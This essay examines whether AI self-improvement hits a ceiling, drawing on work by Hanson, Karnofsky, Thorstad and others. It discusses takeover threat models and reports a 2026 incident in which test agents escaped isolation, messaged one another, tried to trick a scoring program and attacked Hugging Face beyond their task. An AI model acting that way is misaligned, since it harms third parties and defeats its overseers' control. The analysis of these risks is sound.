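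In research, the time experiments take could limit machines as much as a missing mental ability would. Takahashi points out that testing a new physical effect takes as long as the effect does, and that simulating it from its smallest parts usually takes longer. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly a machine analyses the results. Mathematics doesn't have these delays. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think AI may solve old mathematical puzzles and find new materials but make slow progress in messier fields.

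Machines that lacked one faculty might also have trouble improving themselves. Cunningham and colleagues mention research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. If only people have it, AI research can go no faster than people can make those judgments. Training methods can cause a similar problem. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation for training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to come in "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also improves the other process.

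*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is a completely different achievement from creating a process that sustains itself. It predicts that major advances requiring new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future. Even if that is right, AI research could go much faster. If people had to do only a tenth of the work, a decade of progress might take little more than a year.

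### Every faculty stops at human level

Machines no better than people at any task could still work faster, as Chalmers pointed out, and their owners could make as many copies as they could afford to run.

The economist Robin Hanson explored such a world in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that people learn to emulate brains before they find any other way to build human-level AI. His emulated workers, or "ems", have the abilities of the people whose brains they copy, but a typical em runs about a thousand times faster. Employers copy the best workers as often as they like, and run many of the copies for a single short task. The copies compete until wages fall close to the cost of running an em. Biological humans retire on their investments. The economy might double every month, so this era could end in a year or two, which would feel like a thousand years or more to the ems.

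Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thought the monthly doubling was the wildest claim in the book, and the bottleneck calculation gives a reason to doubt it. Factories, mines and power stations would have to double every month too, and builders normally allow concrete 28 days to reach its full strength. But Hanson's prediction about wages doesn't depend on such rapid growth. If running an em costs a dollar an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more than that for the same desk work. This would be a disaster for people who live on their wages and have no investments.

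If AI were bounded at human level, self-improvement could continue, but it would not make individual machines more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that even with a hard ceiling on what AI can do, algorithms could improve at a growing rate, in the sense of reaching a given level of ability with less computation. Human-level machines could therefore design human-level machines that need less computation, and there would be more and more of them.

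Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that numbers alone could make human-level machines dangerous. Using estimates from Cotra's report, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and grow in number. He thinks they could win if they all worked together against people.

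He gets such a large population because he assumes that training takes an extremely large amount of computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, a copy uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A training run of 10³¹ FLOP would use as much computation as 300 million copies do in a year. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would use only as much as 3,000 copies do. If human-level AI came from a run that small, its developer would need many other computers to run a large population. A one-gigawatt data centre filled with H100 chips could run about 700,000 copies, which is more than almost any company employs but far fewer than Karnofsky imagines.

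Takahashi gives another reason to doubt arguments from numbers. Many problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computation helps only a little. If planning one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation, a thousand times as much allows only three more steps. Copies in different places also need time to exchange information and agree on what to do. This is a good argument that many human-level machines together would not make a superhuman planner. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky, because an army or a company mostly needs many people doing ordinary work, and copies could do much of that.

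People could also switch the machines off, or use other AI systems against them. Karnofsky answers that the copies might persuade or pay people to help them, and might get control of computers that their owners could not shut down. He says a balance of power between AI systems would not protect people if the systems sided with one another, but he only assumes that they would. His essay deliberately leaves aside why AI systems would turn against people, and argues that the ability to win would be worrying enough. But most armies could overthrow their governments, and most never try. People have long experience of what keeps soldiers loyal, though, and very little of what would keep millions of copied machines loyal.

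### Machines pass people only modestly

If each gain were smaller than the last, as in the case against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, machines might improve themselves forever without getting far. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a reason to expect this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he writes that most AI systems up to then had improved easily at first and then only with great difficulty.

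In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow. He accepts that machines may get close to human intelligence but doubts that they will then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. In 1960, researchers using a similar projection calculated that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

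Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. His third reason is bottlenecks. He applies the calculation above to the steps of an algorithm, crediting the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. His fourth reason is physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. His last reason is that enormous increases in computation have brought only steady gains in chess, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins.

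The argument from steady gains depends on the scale of measurement. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises steadily, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The argument about ideas is stronger, but it has the same weakness as Allen's complexity brake, because research effort can grow too. Thorstad notes that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace because companies put far more people and money into the work. AI systems that could do research might provide a similar increase in research effort.

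Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the increase would be large enough. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. They ask when this loop would make progress in AI keep speeding up without any more people or computers. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

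They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate from past models that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, which makes the last term 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

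So far it seems to have added less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

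They stress that the calculation is rough and that the gain per point has probably been rising, which an average over 16 points could hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. But engineering is only part of research. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computation for research and development went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and faster engineers may have to wait for the experiments to finish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that some of the gain from a better model may be lost before it reaches the next one, and that the delay between models matters. If a new model takes three months to train and test, there can be only four generations a year.

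Machines could still surpass people if the loop were below the threshold. Progress would depend on adding people, chips and money, as it does now, and would slow when these became scarce. The slowdown could come above or below human level.

If machines were only slightly better than people, the difference would matter most where small advantages add up. A player who has a 55% chance of winning each independent game has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. A company that trades shares or negotiates contracts thousands of times a year could rely on such an advantage. In most jobs, the cost of the machines would probably matter more than their small advantage. If computation were expensive, companies would use machines where the advantage was most valuable and employ people for the rest.

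A small lead would be unlikely to let one machine take over the world. Takahashi calls such a takeover the singleton scenario, in which a single agent keeps improving until it can counter anything its opponents might do. In his multipolar scenario, a takeover remains possible, but treaties or competition between agents prevent it. He thinks a singleton would need overwhelmingly more predictive power than its rivals. He makes an exception for an agent that gets a temporary lead by luck and uses it to pull far ahead before the others can catch up.

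### The bound is only a delay

A delay could end suddenly. If a person must do a tenth of a job and machines already do the rest 100 times faster, making the machines another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. But if the machines then learn to do the last tenth at the same speed, the whole job goes 1,000 times faster, and years of improvement that had seemed almost useless take full effect at once.

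Real workplaces would not change that quickly, because companies have to buy equipment and learn to trust it, and governments may step in. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The change could still come too fast for many people. A surgeon who starts training at 18 may work until 65, so a 30-year delay would end in the middle of her career.

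Self-improvement that had stalled for lack of one ability could also resume. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to make it harder for workers and institutions to adapt, and to give a company with a small technical lead much more power over its rivals. Such an acceleration would also leave less time to build safeguards. Some existing safeguards might fail at the same time if their designers had relied on machines lacking the same ability.

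### Would a bound make AI safe?

A bound near human level would rule out dangers that depend on an intelligence far beyond ours. Thorstad thinks it is much harder to argue that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its power without such an intelligence. If AI improves slowly, people and rival systems have time to react. Hacking, money and influence might not be enough to destroy humanity, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. And if the danger is far off, anyone who wants people to act on it now has to explain why they should.

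Karnofsky answers these objections only in part. He explains how human-level machines might gather resources, but says much less about why they would all cooperate. Still, Thorstad's objections concern the worst outcomes, and AI could do great harm without ending civilisation.

Takahashi describes one way limited machines could become a lasting problem. In his ecosystem scenario, machines stop improving before any of them can dominate the rest, but people come to rely on a network of them, much as they rely on the internet and the power grid. Companies use the machines to save money, and the machines grow dependent on one another. Eventually nobody can predict how the network will behave or shut it down without stopping much of what people do. In some versions, every machine is less intelligent than a person. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations, order its drugs and manage its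 records might be unable to work without it, even if no single program could do a nurse's job.

An incident in July 2026 showed that machines with uneven abilities can do harm. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves, could break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

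Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so agents looked for ways to trick the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included such a check, so much of their effort was unnecessary even for cheating. The agents were good at hacking and at dividing up work, and poor judgment made them more dangerous, because they misjudged the test and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

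METR's account has some gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long records to review, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data.

Cotra was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which might spread to systems governments depend on. This is her impression, not a measurement. One reader doubted that most ways of taking over would be available so soon. Another suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to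 complete a task, and that secrecy and cooperation happened to help. That may be right, but it is not very reassuring, because developers routinely give agents difficult tasks.

### Deciding without knowing

Governments and companies must plan without knowing whether a bound exists. If they assume one and are wrong, machines will pass the supposed limit before anyone has prepared safeguards or help for people who lose their jobs.

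Ignoring a real bound is also harmful. Investors could lose large sums on data centres, and societies could lose skills. For example, a hospital that stops training young doctors because it expects machines to replace them will need a decade or more to recover if that never happens. Thorstad says belief in runaway machine intelligence has also helped move charitable donations away from global health.

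A precaution can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a bound probably exists. Suppose it costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if machines go far beyond people. It is worth paying for if the chance of machines doing so is more than 5%, so someone who is 80% sure of a bound should still pay. This reasoning assumes that the precaution works, and it can justify almost any expense if people are free to imagine a large enough disaster.

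Thorstad doubts that early precautions will work. Methods for making the rule-based AI of the 1980s safe would be of little use for today's neural networks, and later generations will know more and may be richer. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines that need them, and compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. They add that present and future systems share many safety problems. This point is the most convincing, because work on a problem that already exists is useful even if machines never improve.

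Properly isolating test agents and letting outsiders investigate when something goes wrong are both precautions of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether a particular round of training caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, but it would be useful whether or not machines ever surpass people. Hospitals and power companies could also practise working without AI, which would help them in an ordinary breakdown as well as in Takahashi's ecosystem.

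Other precautions cost little unless people turn out to need them. Under a "windfall clause", an AI company promises to share any profits above some very high level. If a bound keeps its profits below that level, the company pays nothing. Similarly, insurance for workers against wage losses caused by AI would pay out only if those losses occurred.

People can also try to find out sooner whether progress is stalling. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If AI is doing a growing share of the research while progress slows, something else is probably holding it back, and the spending figures could help show whether it is people, computation or data.
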